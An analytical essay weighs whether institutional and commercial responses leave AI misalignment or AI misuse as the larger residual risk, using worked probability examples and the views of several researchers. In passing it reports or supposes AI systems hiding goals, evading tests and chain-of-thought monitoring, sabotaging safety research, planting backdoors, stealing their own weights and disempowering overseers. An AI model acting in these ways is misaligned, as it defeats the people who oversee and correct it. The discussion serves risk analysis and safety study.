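# Whether commercial and institutional responses leave misalignment as the largest remaining AI risk

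## The claim and what residual risk means

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train and sell access to general-purpose AI models that can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Researchers often sort the dangers of these models by who wants the harm. Misuse is when a person uses a model to cause harm, and misalignment is when a model does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted. Governments, companies and charities have to decide how much effort each danger deserves, which depends on what other people will do about it in the meantime. For example, police investigate crimes and engineers repair faulty products. The residual risk is the danger that remains after all such work.

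Some people argue that police, biosecurity regimes and developers' trust-and-safety teams (the staff who detect, block and report harmful use by customers) already counter misuse, which leaves misalignment as the largest remaining AI risk. Others reply that a developer loses money when its own product misbehaves, and will therefore fix misalignment sooner than it will stop third parties from doing harm. Both sides accept that a forecast has to account for these responses, but they disagree about whether the response to misuse or the response to misalignment will remove more risk.

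### Misuse, misalignment and the cases in between

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, gives the example of a hacker who attacks critical infrastructure with a model's help. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developer and user did not intend. The paper's example is a system that confidently gives answers it has learned are wrong but that pass a human overseer's checks. Accidents, such as an AI agent overloading a power line because it does not know the line needs maintenance, fall into neither category. Neither does structural risk, which is harm from competition or interaction that no single actor intends.

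The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) introduced the idea of structural risk in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They thought that the usual division into misuse and accidents considered only the last step in the causal chain. Their example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, so better sensors would not have helped. They also found that engineers had switched off the emergency brake for fear that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors.

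Many imaginable AI disasters fall into more than one category of risk. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, describes a businessman, Bob, who buys an AI system to plan his company's strategy. He suspects that such systems will control everything in several hundred years, but he buys it anyway because his own choice is between a thriving company and a struggling one. The systems eventually do take everything, and they use it to keep certain businesses nominally successful. Grace concludes that this outcome required both misuse by Bob and misalignment in the AI. Shah and colleagues give a more direct example, in which a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the model).

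How we classify cases that involve both misuse and misalignment can change which risk ranks higher. Suppose that pure misuse carries a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, pure misalignment 1 percent, and mixed cases another 2 percent. Misuse is the larger risk, at 4 percent to 1, if the mixed cases count as misuse, but misalignment is larger, at 3 percent to 2, if they count as misalignment.

A single measure can also affect both risks. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, point out that a model which does what its developer intends will usually refuse to help a customer who wants a bioweapon, so better alignment with the developer also reduces misuse. Aligning a model only with its user can increase misuse. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible and only afterwards to be harmless. A tester posing as an anti-AI radical reported that the early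 version suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them.

### The two arguments

Set out in premises, the claim that misalignment is what remains runs as follows.

1. Misuse has dedicated institutions working against it: police, intelligence services, biosecurity regimes, trust-and-safety teams.
2. Misalignment has few such institutions.
3. The institutions that work against misuse succeed. They remove most of the risk and will go on doing so as models improve.
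4. Therefore misalignment is the largest AI risk left.

The conclusion follows only if two further assumptions hold: that misalignment and misuse start as risks of roughly the same size, and that the lack of a dedicated institution means little risk gets removed. Even then, the argument would show only that misalignment exceeds misuse, and structural risk might exceed both. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their strategy because a developer can do little about them alone, which doesn't imply that those risks are small.

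The argument depends mostly on premise 3. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025), an essay on artificial superintelligence by the physicist Michael Nielsen, supports it by describing how society can control the equipment for synthesising viruses, screen orders for dangerous sequences, and bring in law enforcement and intelligence agencies, much as it has handled earlier technologies. Nielsen calls this the best skeptical response to his own scenario of an engineered pandemic. He expects it to work in the short term but to become much harder to defend after that, because institutions need time to adapt and a sudden jump in capability may not allow any. *Thoughts on Governing Catastrophic AI Misuse Risk* (Ben_N, 2026), a forum post, is more hopeful about controls on physical inputs such as synthetic DNA, because they work however weak the model's own safeguards are. The post treats open-weight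 models as the hard case, because their parameters are published and anyone can run them where the developer can neither monitor nor block their use.

The reply from developers' incentives has the same shape.

1. A misaligned model is a worse product. Customers leave it and the developer loses money.
2. Developers therefore look for misalignment and fix it as it appears, whether or not anyone outside asks them to.
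3. The harm from misuse falls mostly on third parties, so developers have a weaker reason to prevent it.
4. The expected response therefore removes a larger share of misalignment than of misuse.
5. Therefore misuse is the larger risk left.

This argument, too, needs the starting risks to be comparable. Its main virtue is that it goes straight for the hidden assumption in the first argument: misalignment may lack dedicated institutions because it does not need them. Nielsen calls alignment work a form of "market-supplied safety" and thinks that the market leaves other protections, above all against the spread of dangerous technologies, badly undersupplied. (He is careful to deny that this makes him someone who worries about misuse instead of rogue AI. His concern is the destructive power that AI confers, whoever ends up holding it.)

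Guest and colleagues accept part of the second premise but limit it. Developers already have strong reasons to make their systems useful, so alignment work that mainly does that is less likely to be underfunded. Work that mainly reduces large-scale risk lacks that incentive. They also describe a "dangerous valley" in which a partly aligned system may be safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but still too dangerous for the release to benefit society, because other people bear much of the harm if it fails. Companies could stop fixing their systems at that point. The reply therefore needs to show that the bugs companies fix include the ones that could lead to catastrophe.

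### Calculating what remains

In NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US standards agency's guidance on AI, risk combines the probability of an event with the magnitude of its consequences, and residual risk is the risk that remains "after risk treatment". If everyone agrees on how bad an event must be to count, only the probability varies, and the arithmetic is short:

residual risk = risk without a response × (1 − share of the risk that the response removes)

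Take two risks that each start at 10 percent. The figures are invented, to show how the formula behaves.

| | Risk without a response | Share removed | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 10% | 80% | 2% |
| Misalignment, weaker response | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Misalignment, stronger response | 10% | 90% | 1% |

Misalignment is two and a half times as large as misuse with the weaker response and half as large with the stronger one, so the ranking reverses even though the AI systems are the same. The ranking changes at 80 percent, where both risks are 2 percent.

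When institutions already remove most of a risk, small disagreements about the share they remove make a large proportional difference to the risk that remains. If the risk starts at 10 percent, raising the share removed from 50 to 55 percent cuts the residual risk by a tenth, from 5 percent to 4.5, while raising it from 90 to 95 percent cuts the residual in half, from 1 percent to 0.5. Two people can therefore agree that institutions work against misuse and still differ twofold or more about how much misuse risk remains. No one has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the shares.

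The starting figures are just as open to dispute. If misalignment started at 2 percent instead of 10, it could not exceed the table's 2 percent for misuse, even if nobody tried to reduce it. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he sees no particularly compelling argument that AI systems end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default. Someone who shares that view can reject the claim about misalignment without having any opinion about markets or police.

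Residual risk also depends on whose responses the calculation includes. IEC's *residual risk* (2013), a glossary entry from the International Electrotechnical Commission, distinguishes the risk left after a product's designer has taken protective measures from the risk left after the user has added more. Suppose a developer's safeguards cut a 10 percent misuse risk to 5 percent, and police and biosecurity measures remove 60 percent of what remains, leaving 2 percent. Suppose the developer also cuts a 10 percent misalignment risk to 5 percent, but nobody else reduces it further. The two risks are equal after the developer's safeguards, but after everyone has acted, the misalignment risk is still 5 percent and the misuse risk is 2 percent. This is the situation described in the first argument, and a company that looks only at its own safeguards would miss it.

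One of NIST's definitions of *residual risk* covers only the risk left after an organisation has documented and performed its responses. Most of the responses in the dispute about AI have not happened yet, so the share of risk they will remove has to be forecast.

Published estimates often include part of that forecast, and this is easy to miss. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, gave one such estimate in an August 2019 interview, published by AI Impacts as *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. He guessed, very roughly, at a 90 percent chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against humans, even without extra effort from longtermists (people who give priority to the far future). Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, attributes Shah's optimism largely to his belief that AI would develop gradually and that researchers would correct safety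 problems as they came up. The other 10 percent therefore already allows for the ordinary work of AI researchers. Anyone who entered it in the first column of the table, as the risk without a response, and then subtracted that work would count the work twice.

### Money spent, risk removed and neglectedness

People on both sides confuse three claims: that a risk gets little money, that little of it has been removed, and that it deserves more attention. Spending doesn't show how much risk has been removed, because a large budget can buy very little safety if the problem is hard or the money goes to the wrong things. Of the three, only the share of risk removed enters the formula.

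Neglectedness is how little effort a problem receives relative to its size. The term comes from attempts to work out where an extra person or dollar would do the most good. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, multiplies neglectedness by scale, which is the good that would come from solving the whole problem, and by solvability, which is the fraction of the remaining problem that doubling the effort would solve. Neglectedness matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first, so each further dollar achieves less. It is therefore a reason to expect more from extra effort, but it does not measure how dangerous a problem is.

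A risk that receives heavy spending can remain larger than one that everyone ignores. If spending removes four fifths of a 30 percent risk, the remaining 6 percent is still far larger than a neglected risk of 0.1 percent. Cancer research receives enormous budgets, yet by 80,000 Hours' figures cancer still accounts for 8 percent of ill health worldwide, compared with 2.7 percent for malaria.

There can therefore be a good case for working on misalignment even if it is not the largest remaining risk. Suppose the risk from misuse is 2 percent and the risk from misalignment is 1 percent. If another ten million dollars would remove a hundredth of the misuse risk or a tenth of the misalignment risk, spending it on misuse would reduce risk by 0.02 percentage points, while spending it on misalignment would reduce risk by 0.1. So a high place on a priority list doesn't by itself show that a risk is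 the largest. 80,000 Hours places loss of control among its "core problems" and catastrophic AI misuse among its "emerging priorities", but its core problems also include engineered pandemics, and a pandemic engineered with an AI system's help would be misuse.

80,000 Hours adds two cautions. The first is that neglect is a good reason to work on a problem only if other people neglect it for bad reasons. Ageing causes almost two thirds of ill health by its estimate, but few institutes are devoted to it, partly because many scientists believe it is very hard to solve. The second is that much useful effort is indirect. Most progress against ageing has probably come from biomedical researchers who were working on something else. Similarly, counting only staff with "alignment" or "misuse" in their job titles leaves out engineers who may reduce misalignment while trying to make a product reliable,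 and a detective who may stop an AI-assisted poisoner without having heard of AI safety.

### What counts as catastrophic

There is no agreed threshold for a catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, cites Bostrom and Ćirković for ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage, and the Global Challenges Foundation for a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people. In a survey reported in Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), 272 experts considered harm that could kill millions. A million deaths is a reasonable minimum for a catastrophe. Extinction is a different event, and a RAND Corporation scientist argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that it would be much harder to cause than people assume.

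Raising the threshold from a million deaths to extinction can reverse the ranking. Under the stronger response in the table, the risk of a catastrophe that kills a million people is 2 percent from misuse and 1 percent from misalignment. If one in a hundred of those misuse catastrophes and one in ten of the misalignment catastrophes went on to kill everyone, the risk of extinction would be 0.02 percent from misuse and 0.1 percent from misalignment.

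There is some reason to expect a difference in that direction. Most attackers want something short of human extinction, and survivors of an attack can regroup, whereas a capable AI system with its own aims might keep acting against them. But the ten-to-one ratio is invented, and two points in Nielsen's essay weigh against relying on it. Some groups have wanted the end of the world, including the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which made sarin gas in the 1990s. And a catastrophe that leaves most people alive could still lead to extinction through war, infrastructure failure or ecological collapse.

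Lower thresholds include more kinds of risk. Ben_N doubts that cyberattacks alone could be truly catastrophic, but a threshold of ten trillion dollars in damage, with no deaths required, might include them, which would make the risk from misuse larger. Shah and colleagues use a high threshold, "severe harm", meaning incidents that significantly harm humanity. They think accidents are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to reach it, and acknowledge that this is partly because the threshold is so high.

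## The case that misalignment is what remains

People who rank misalignment first among AI risks seldom publish the whole argument. They usually give one part, such as how few people work on the problem, and leave out the comparison with misuse needed to support that ranking. The full case combines arguments that different authors made for different purposes.

### Who makes the argument

The most prominent organisation to hold this view is 80,000 Hours. Its 2025 profile *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, by Cody Fenwick and Zershaaneh Qureshi, gives these risks the organisation's highest priority rating. The profile concerns the most dangerous form of misalignment, in which an AI system has long-term goals that its developers did not intend. Such a system could gather money, computing power and influence, which help with almost any goal, and then disempower the humans who might switch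 it off. After reviewing a range of threats to humanity's survival, the organisation thinks that a catastrophe caused by AI "seems most likely". Benjamin Hilton, who wrote an earlier version of the profile in 2022, called power-seeking AI "what I see as the biggest issue". Neither version bases its ranking on an estimate of how much of each risk will remain after police and companies respond.

Holden Karnofsky came closer to that in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which explained in 2016 why the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder, would make AI a priority. He did not want misuse to "dominate our thinking" about AI any more than it does for other powerful technologies. He also found little technical work on what he called accident risks, which include AI systems pursuing goals that their programmers did not intend. Both points are premises of the argument. But Karnofsky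 also wanted more institutions to work on misuse, and his estimate of the residual risk from accidents was fairly low. He doubted that a catastrophic accident was very likely once he allowed for the precautions he expected people to take. He did not say whether the residual risk from misuse was even lower, and he warned that he might change his mind within a year.

AI researchers as a group don't clearly share the ranking. 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* describes a 2023 survey in which 1,345 of them rated their concern about eleven scenarios. Seventy-three percent felt substantial or extreme concern that AI would let dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Neither of the two scenarios about AI systems with the wrong goals was in the top five, where the lowest figure was 71 percent. The question didn't separate a scenario's likelihood from its severity, so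 the answers don't establish which risk is larger.

### Why misuse looks manageable

Most of the AI misuse people fear consists of familiar crimes committed with a better tool. Someone who makes a nerve agent with a model's help breaks the same law as someone who makes one with a chemistry textbook, and the same detectives and courts can deal with both. Society would have to adapt its existing institutions, which is easier than creating new ones.

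In a June 2023 essay for his firm, a16z, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that existing laws already cover criminal uses of AI. Hacking into the Pentagon, robbing a bank, making a bioweapon and committing a terrorist attack are all crimes, he wrote, so the authorities can prevent them where possible and prosecute them otherwise. "We don't even need new laws," he added, though he would ban any new bad use that turned up. *Why AI may not save the world*, a forum reply, quotes the passage.

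Criminal law can prevent harm as well as punish it. Laws against conspiracy and attempted murder, for example, let police arrest people before anyone dies. But Andreessen's examples differ in what happens when prevention fails. A bank can survive a robbery, so a trial afterwards is a tolerable second best. A trial after an engineered pandemic is nearly worthless, so protection against catastrophes has to come from prevention. In an excerpt from the same essay in Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023), Andreessen also argues that nobody can keep AI from criminals the way governments keep plutonium from them, because AI is only "math and code". That would make prevention harder.

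Andreessen accepts that AI will help "bad people to do bad things" and trusts the law to cope, but he does not conclude that misalignment is the larger risk. He dismisses four of the five common fears about AI as unreal, including the idea that AI will "come to life and kill us". He puts the risk of misalignment at about zero even before any institution acts, so it makes no difference to him that none works to reduce it. Someone who agrees with him that the law can cope with misuse still needs a separate reason to fear misaligned AI.

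The second argument is that police know how to catch human criminals. Plotters have to live somewhere, buy equipment and, unless they work alone, trust one another. An investigator can trace the purchases, recruit an informant or pose as a supplier, and an arrest takes the plotter out of action. Little of this would work on a misaligned AI system. 80,000 Hours imagines a developer running hundreds of millions of copies of a system that works at roughly human level. If the original has a concealed goal, all the copies share it, and shutting down one leaves the rest running. The copies could also behave well for years, until they had enough control over the economy to act at little risk to themselves.

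The contrast between catching human criminals and catching misaligned models is real but easy to overstate. A developer can read its model's written reasoning, repeat the same temptation many times, and plant fake passwords to see whether the model takes them. No detective can do the same with a suspect. These methods work less well if the model can tell that it is being tested or learns to keep its plans out of its written reasoning, and 80,000 Hours cites early experiments in which models did each. AI may also make human criminals harder to catch, because plots often fail when somebody talks, and an attacker who gets expert help from a model needs fewer accomplices.

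Defenders can use AI too. In its profile of misuse, 80,000 Hours describes systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA, watch purchases and laboratory activity for signs of a weapons programme, and spot cyberattacks as they happen. It also expects large companies and governments such as those of the US and China to control the most capable AI, which would give defenders the better tools. (It lists the ways this could fail: attackers might steal a model, get round its safeguards or use an open-weight one.)

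People defending against misalignment may not be able to trust their own tools. Safety researchers already rely heavily on AI systems, and a misaligned system could sabotage their research or plant backdoors in its successors, as 80,000 Hours points out. Police who use AI to look for a poisoner don't normally have to wonder whether it is helping the poisoner, and if they did, they would be dealing with misalignment as well as misuse. This may be the hardest part of the case to answer, because it gives a reason to expect the gap between the two risks to widen as AI improves.

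All three supports apply to a misuser who is weaker than the state, but not to a president who uses AI to stage a coup, because the police may answer to him, or to the head of an AI company who has full authority over the model. 80,000 Hours lists extreme power concentration as a core problem separate from misuse. The usual definition of misuse implies that an AI-assisted coup counts, and counting it makes the risk from misuse larger than that division suggests.

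For wars between states, the relevant institutions are treaties and norms. 80,000 Hours partly credits international norms for the fact that no country has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. But it fears that AI could produce new weapons of mass destruction so quickly that "our institutions may not be able to keep up", and it puts the chance of a war between great powers before 2050 at one in three. So although 80,000 Hours ranks power-seeking AI highest, it does not believe that misuse is under control.

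### Why misalignment might go unrepaired

No ministry, treaty or police force is dedicated to misalignment. Some governments have set up AI safety institutes, and Guest and colleagues suggested that these could pass sensitive alignment findings between researchers. But an institute that studies a problem does not replace detectives and prosecutors who pursue it. The criminal law that Andreessen relies on is a poor substitute, because it mostly requires a person who intended harm or recklessly ignored the danger. When an AI system does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted, there may be no such person.

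The number of people working on the problem is also small. 80,000 Hours estimates that a few thousand people work on major AI risks of all kinds, up from about 300 in 2022. The Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, employs 3,000 to 4,000.

Developers have far more engineers than that working to make their products behave. 80,000 Hours argues that customers can reject only what they can see, in reply to the objection that nobody would buy a house-cleaning robot that also tried to disempower its owner. A system that hid its real goals would look useful and harmless, and a company racing its competitors might sell it without discovering those goals.

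Customers are unlikely to notice a very rare fault. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful, unprompted, once in every ten million tasks. A firm that gives it a thousand tasks a month would wait more than eight hundred years, on average, to see this happen, so it would have no reason to change suppliers. But a developer whose customers run ten million tasks a day would have about one case a day to find. Rarity alone therefore wouldn't stop the developer from finding and fixing the fault. Misalignment would be harder to fix in a system that behaves well in every one of those tasks because it has not yet had an opportunity to misbehave that was worth taking.

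Guest and colleagues add that developers get quick feedback on usefulness, from customers and standard tests, but much poorer feedback on large-scale risk. A company that spends heavily on reducing that risk can fall behind one that spends on usefulness. Fixing the visible faults may even do harm. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users and told a reporter that it loved him. Guest and colleagues think Microsoft could have used existing training methods to make the chatbot less blatantly misaligned, but that its failure to do so may have been good for the world. The methods might not have worked on more capable systems, and the public would have had less warning if the chatbot had been polite.

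That is a plausible account of how a dangerous fault could survive in a successful product, but it doesn't show that such faults are common. A company whose staff fear them also has reasons to look for problems that customers don't complain about.

### What would have to be true

The argument succeeds only if several claims hold together, and evidence could count for or against each of them.

1. Misalignment is a large enough risk to begin with. Joe Carlsmith, whose 2021 report informed the 80,000 Hours profile, first put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 5 percent and later at more than 10. His reviewers' estimates, which 80,000 Hours collects, ran from 0.00002 percent to more than 77. Experiments on whether ordinary training gives AI systems lasting goals of their own would narrow the range.

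2. Institutions stop catastrophic attacks as well as ordinary crimes. The record of past plots is useful here only if it separates those that police broke up from those that failed because the plotters were incompetent. A capable model could supply the missing competence, so failures of that kind say little about the future.

3. The response to misuse keeps pace with AI. One could compare the time between a leading model's gaining a dangerous ability and an open-weight model's matching it with the time that governments take to put controls in place. The controls would also have to work against people whose AI obeys them perfectly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that AI with general human-level abilities would create a substantial risk of misuse even if it were aligned.

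4. AI helps defenders at least as much as attackers. In computer security, researchers can give both sides the same model and see who gains. In biology the comparison has to include the months needed to make and distribute a vaccine, which better software may not shorten much.

5. The people most likely to cause a catastrophe are weaker than the institutions meant to stop them. A serious risk of AI-assisted coups would count against this.

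6. Commercial repair leaves dangerous misalignment in place. Researchers can test this by training a hidden goal into a model and asking a developer's staff, using their normal methods, to find it. If they reliably succeed with capable models that are trying to avoid detection, the argument loses much of its force.

7. Work against misuse doesn't remove misalignment risk as a side effect. *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, a forum post, argues that society will have to solve deliberate harm first and that alignment will then be much easier, though the post allows that methods built for weaker systems might fail on stronger ones. Some overlap is certain. A company that refuses to synthesise a dangerous virus refuses whether the order comes from a terrorist or from an AI system. The test is how many routes to catastrophe a misaligned system would have that avoid such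 controls.

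## The case that misuse is what remains

A company that uses an AI model to pay its invoices will complain if the model pays the wrong people. It can show the developer what went wrong, ask for its money back and move to a competitor. A fraudster who uses the same model to write fake invoices has no reason to complain if they fool people. His victims are not the developer's customers, and he will try to hide the fraud from the developer.

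The case for misuse as the largest residual risk starts from this difference. The customers whom misalignment harms report it, while the people who know about misuse hide it. Preventing misuse can also make the product worse, because safeguards strict enough to stop a would-be poisoner will turn away some honest chemists. Business customers tend to move to the most reliable model and criminals to the most permissive one, so a single careless developer can supply a great many criminals. (Developers do have something to lose from misuse, since a model's part in a massacre would bring lawsuits and regulators. The argument requires only that this pressure be weaker than the pressure from customers.)

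Most people whose views support this case give reasons to expect that developers will fix misalignment, but they say little about how much misuse will remain.

### Fixing faults as they appear

Shah's rough 90 percent estimate in 2019 rested largely on his expectation that AI progress would be gradual. He told AI Impacts that systems would then fail in minor ways before they could fail in ways that kill everyone. Researchers would look for the cause of each failure instead of patching the symptom and releasing the system again.

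He reasoned about deception in the same way. People would switch off a system that openly worked against them, so he thought a misaligned system could cause extinction only by deceiving them. But he strongly expected that people would first catch a weaker system trying to deceive someone. He also expected developers to be careful because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else.

As an example of researchers responding to a fault, Shah cited the great deal of research that followed when someone noticed that AI systems treated some groups of people unfairly. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. The example is good evidence that a publicised fault attracts researchers, but weaker evidence that companies will wait for a fix, as they would have to if the fault could kill millions of people.

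Shah put the chance of doom at about 70 percent, perhaps more, if AI went from below human level to far above it within a week rather than gradually. He said historical case studies, or studies of how AI researchers deal with problems, could change his mind about whether researchers would fix faults unprompted. He gave no figure for misuse, so his 90 percent estimate alone doesn't show that misuse is the largest risk.

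In his interview with Wiblin, recorded on December 4, 2025, Shah gave a more specific reason for doubting that catastrophic misalignment is the default outcome. Developers train models by rewarding them for succeeding at tasks that last a week or a month at most. A model that learned to cheat in training would probably learn to get a high score by the end of the task. Taking over the world makes sense only for a goal that extends much further into the future. Shah accepted that short-term cheating might develop into something more ambitious, but he didn't think anyone had shown that it would.

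Two of Shah's other remarks to 80,000 Hours make the commercial argument harder to defend. First, he said that the good behavior of current models gives him little reassurance. He became worried about misalignment because people might one day be unable to follow an AI system's reasoning, and current systems are not yet that capable. Satisfied customers are therefore poor evidence about the danger he has in mind. Second, he said that a model's tendency to misbehave can change considerably between versions, because small changes late in training can have large effects. Its abilities are much easier to predict from the previous version. A developer could therefore fix a fault in one model and find a new one in the next, even if AI progress is as gradual as Shah expects.

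Shah also advised people who worry about AI to think of the companies as "apathetic" rather than as adversaries. Google DeepMind's Gemini is a single set of weights that has to follow instructions, answer quickly, speak many languages and meet perhaps a hundred other requirements. A change that makes it safer can unexpectedly interfere with any of the others, so the company can make only a few safety improvements at a time. Shah doesn't think the company is indifferent. It has funded an AGI safety team since well before he joined, though it did not have to. But the team only advises, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can overrule it.

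An apathetic company will fix what its customers complain about, which supports the case for misuse as the larger residual risk. But the way companies make these fixes supports the opposite view. Shah said that filters outside the model are much easier to update than the model itself, and that staff can aim them at particular prompts. Staff can set a filter to block questions about nerve agents, but a hidden goal has no characteristic prompt to block, and removing it would probably mean changing the model. So a developer may find misuse easier to prevent, even if it has a stronger motive to fix misalignment.

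### Shlegeris's doubts about incentives

In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*, Shah defended his view against Buck Shlegeris, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He claimed that everyone has an incentive to align AI, because an aligned system does what its owner wants. He expected people with no special concern for the far future to work on the problem, and thought some already did.

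Shlegeris replied with an example from Uber. He gives almost every driver five stars, although some are clearly more pleasant than others, and Uber doesn't try very hard to get more honest ratings. He allowed that Uber might have good commercial reasons for this. But he feared that AI companies would likewise solve the easy part of alignment and leave the hard part, because something else would always matter more to the business. Customers could end up depending on systems whose faults nobody had found worth fixing.

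Shah thought the engineers would know about such faults and would fix them once AI was doing more important work. If they didn't, a public failure would force them to. He imagined an AI cashier that learns to maximise its tips by giving away free meals. It passes the company's internal checks, but public outcry after its release makes the company improve it.

Shlegeris doubted that either the engineers or the customers would be enough. A developer that insisted on selling only well-aligned products might lose to competitors whose products were more useful. Customers would reward the developer only if they could tell which products were well aligned, and he could think of few cases where buyers had done anything similar. A city government that bought planning advice from a language model, for example, might never think to ask for better alignment.

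Shah answered that regulation usually forces every producer to be safe, as with cars and aircraft. Shlegeris thought that countries without such rules would gain an enormous advantage in AI. Shah then pointed to Waymo, which had introduced self-driving cars more slowly than its competitors. He believed it had done so mostly out of concern for safety. Shlegeris called the example "slightly persuasive".

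Shah put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 5 percent, and Shlegeris put it at 50 percent. Shlegeris thought their most important disagreement might be about how well people would coordinate, or how strongly individual incentives would favor alignment. Both figures already account for the responses each man expected, so they are estimates of residual risk. Someone who puts the residual risk of an existential catastrophe from misuse at 10 percent would rank misuse above misalignment using Shah's figure, but below it using Shlegeris's.

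Their exchange about biosecurity is harder to fit into the case for misuse. Shah offered biosecurity as an example of the world handling a serious danger reasonably well. If he is right, institutions may remove a good deal of misuse risk too. Shlegeris thought that humanity would not survive AI if it handled AI no better. He thought weak biosecurity rules have been tolerable because very few people want to kill everyone, which would also mean that few people have the motive for the worst kind of misuse. General optimism about how society deals with danger is a reason to lower estimates of both misuse and misalignment risk, so it doesn't show which is larger.

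### Alignment as a condition of selling anything

The public and the government, like customers, can make misalignment expensive. In March 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Want to win the AGI race?* that they might refuse to let a developer release a powerful AI system unless the developer could show it was safe. He asked whether anyone would be allowed to deploy "GPT-7" throughout the economy without a reliable way to stop it from breaking the law. He wrote that even a 50% chance of such a barrier would make a convincing solution to alignment worth a great deal of money.

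Aschenbrenner expected the response to AI to be similar in intensity to the response to covid, and probably just as badly organised. In February 2020 he despaired that society was paying no attention to the virus, and a few weeks later the United States was in lockdown. His prediction partly answers Shlegeris's point about buyers, because a frightened public can block a release without being able to judge how well aligned the system is, which leaves the developer to prove its case.

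Aschenbrenner wrote the essay to persuade developers to spend more on alignment, though. He thought they were "not on track" to solve it for superhuman systems and described their plans as closer to improvising and hoping for the best. If the commercial reward for alignment was already obvious, developers were slow to pursue it. He also expected the public to be alarmed by demonstrations of AI designing a bioweapon and by people using AI to hack banks, so public alarm would push developers to prevent misuse as well. It would reduce misalignment more than misuse only to the extent that a ban on releases works better against companies than against criminals, who can use a stolen or open-weight model without anyone's permission.

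In a later forum post, *AI values will be shaped by a variety of forces*, Matthew Barnett (2024) argues that companies that ignore their customers lose them to more responsive competitors, and that laws limit what any company can sell. He therefore expects market forces and regulation to shape the values of AI systems more than developers' personal values do. The post is sometimes taken to show that markets will align AI, but Barnett assumes that the technical problems of alignment are already solved. His argument is about whose wishes an aligned system will serve. If it serves its customers, the law will have to deal with the dangerous customers.

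In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a more general argument for trusting engineers. He compared the fear that a superintelligent system will escape as soon as someone turns it on to a fear that engineers in 1960 would build the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand passengers on it without a test flight. Making turbojets reliable took decades of careful work, and he expected AI to develop the same way. (In an earlier interview, 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, Shah also listed "planes don't crash" as one of three observations that made him a little more optimistic.) TIME's editors added that thousands of passengers had died in the trial and error that made aviation safe. People could learn from those crashes because each one killed only a tiny fraction of humanity.

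LeCun's account of engineering can support the claim that developers will fix misalignment, but not the claim that misuse will outlast it, because he thought both risks were small. He told TIME that open generative models had been available for several years without anyone using them on a massive scale for cyberattacks or to design pathogens, and he compared such fears to the plots of James Bond villains.

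### Dangerous helpers before dangerous agents

*Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* argues that AI will become useful to people who want to do harm before it can cause a catastrophe on its own. The post's example is image generators, which people could misuse even though the models had no ability to plot against anyone. DALL-E blocked pornography and pictures of famous people. When Stable Diffusion, a similar model, became freely available, both were among the first things people made with it.

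A criminal can supply whatever the model lacks. Someone who already has a target, a laboratory and the patience to keep trying may need help with only one step. A misaligned system would have to manage every step itself and keep its developer from switching it off. yieldthought, who defended the post in its comments, added that a person could probably get a system to do anything it might do because of its own bad goals, and somewhat earlier. The commenter imagined someone instructing each new model to become superintelligent and destroy humanity.

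Misuse might also last longer than misalignment. A developer that found a reliable method of alignment could use it in every copy of a model, whereas the police have to stop each new attacker. People who expect developers to solve alignment can argue that misuse starts earlier and will never fully stop.

But the danger that arrives first is not necessarily the larger one. The post disputes an estimate from the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, which put the chance that misaligned AI would destroy humanity or drastically limit its future at 15 percent if anyone developed human-level AI by 2070. According to the post, that figure applies only if humanity first survives the deliberate misuse of weaker systems. yieldthought put the overall risk from misalignment "well below 5%". If deaths from earlier misuse alone explained the lower figure, they would have to keep humanity from ever facing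 misaligned AI in more than two-thirds of cases. But yieldthought also counted futures in which work on misuse solves most of misalignment, or in which the difficulty of preventing misuse slows AI research until after 2070.

Another commenter pointed out that misuse removes the later danger from misalignment only if it is itself existential, or at least stops AI development. An attack that killed a million people could leave every AI company in business, with the risk from misalignment still to come. And if early failures teach developers how to fix misalignment, as Shah expects, early attacks should also teach governments how to stop misuse. The earlier start of misuse therefore increases its total risk only if attacks become catastrophic before defenders have learned enough from smaller ones.

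### Evidence that would settle it

The argument for misuse depends on the following claims, which researchers could check.

1. Misaligned systems fail in small ways first. After a serious incident, investigators should usually be able to find milder cases of the same fault in earlier models. Several serious incidents without such warnings would count heavily against Shah's account.

2. Developers repair the cause of a fault. Outside testers could take a fault that a developer claims to have fixed and look for it in unfamiliar tasks and in the developer's next model.

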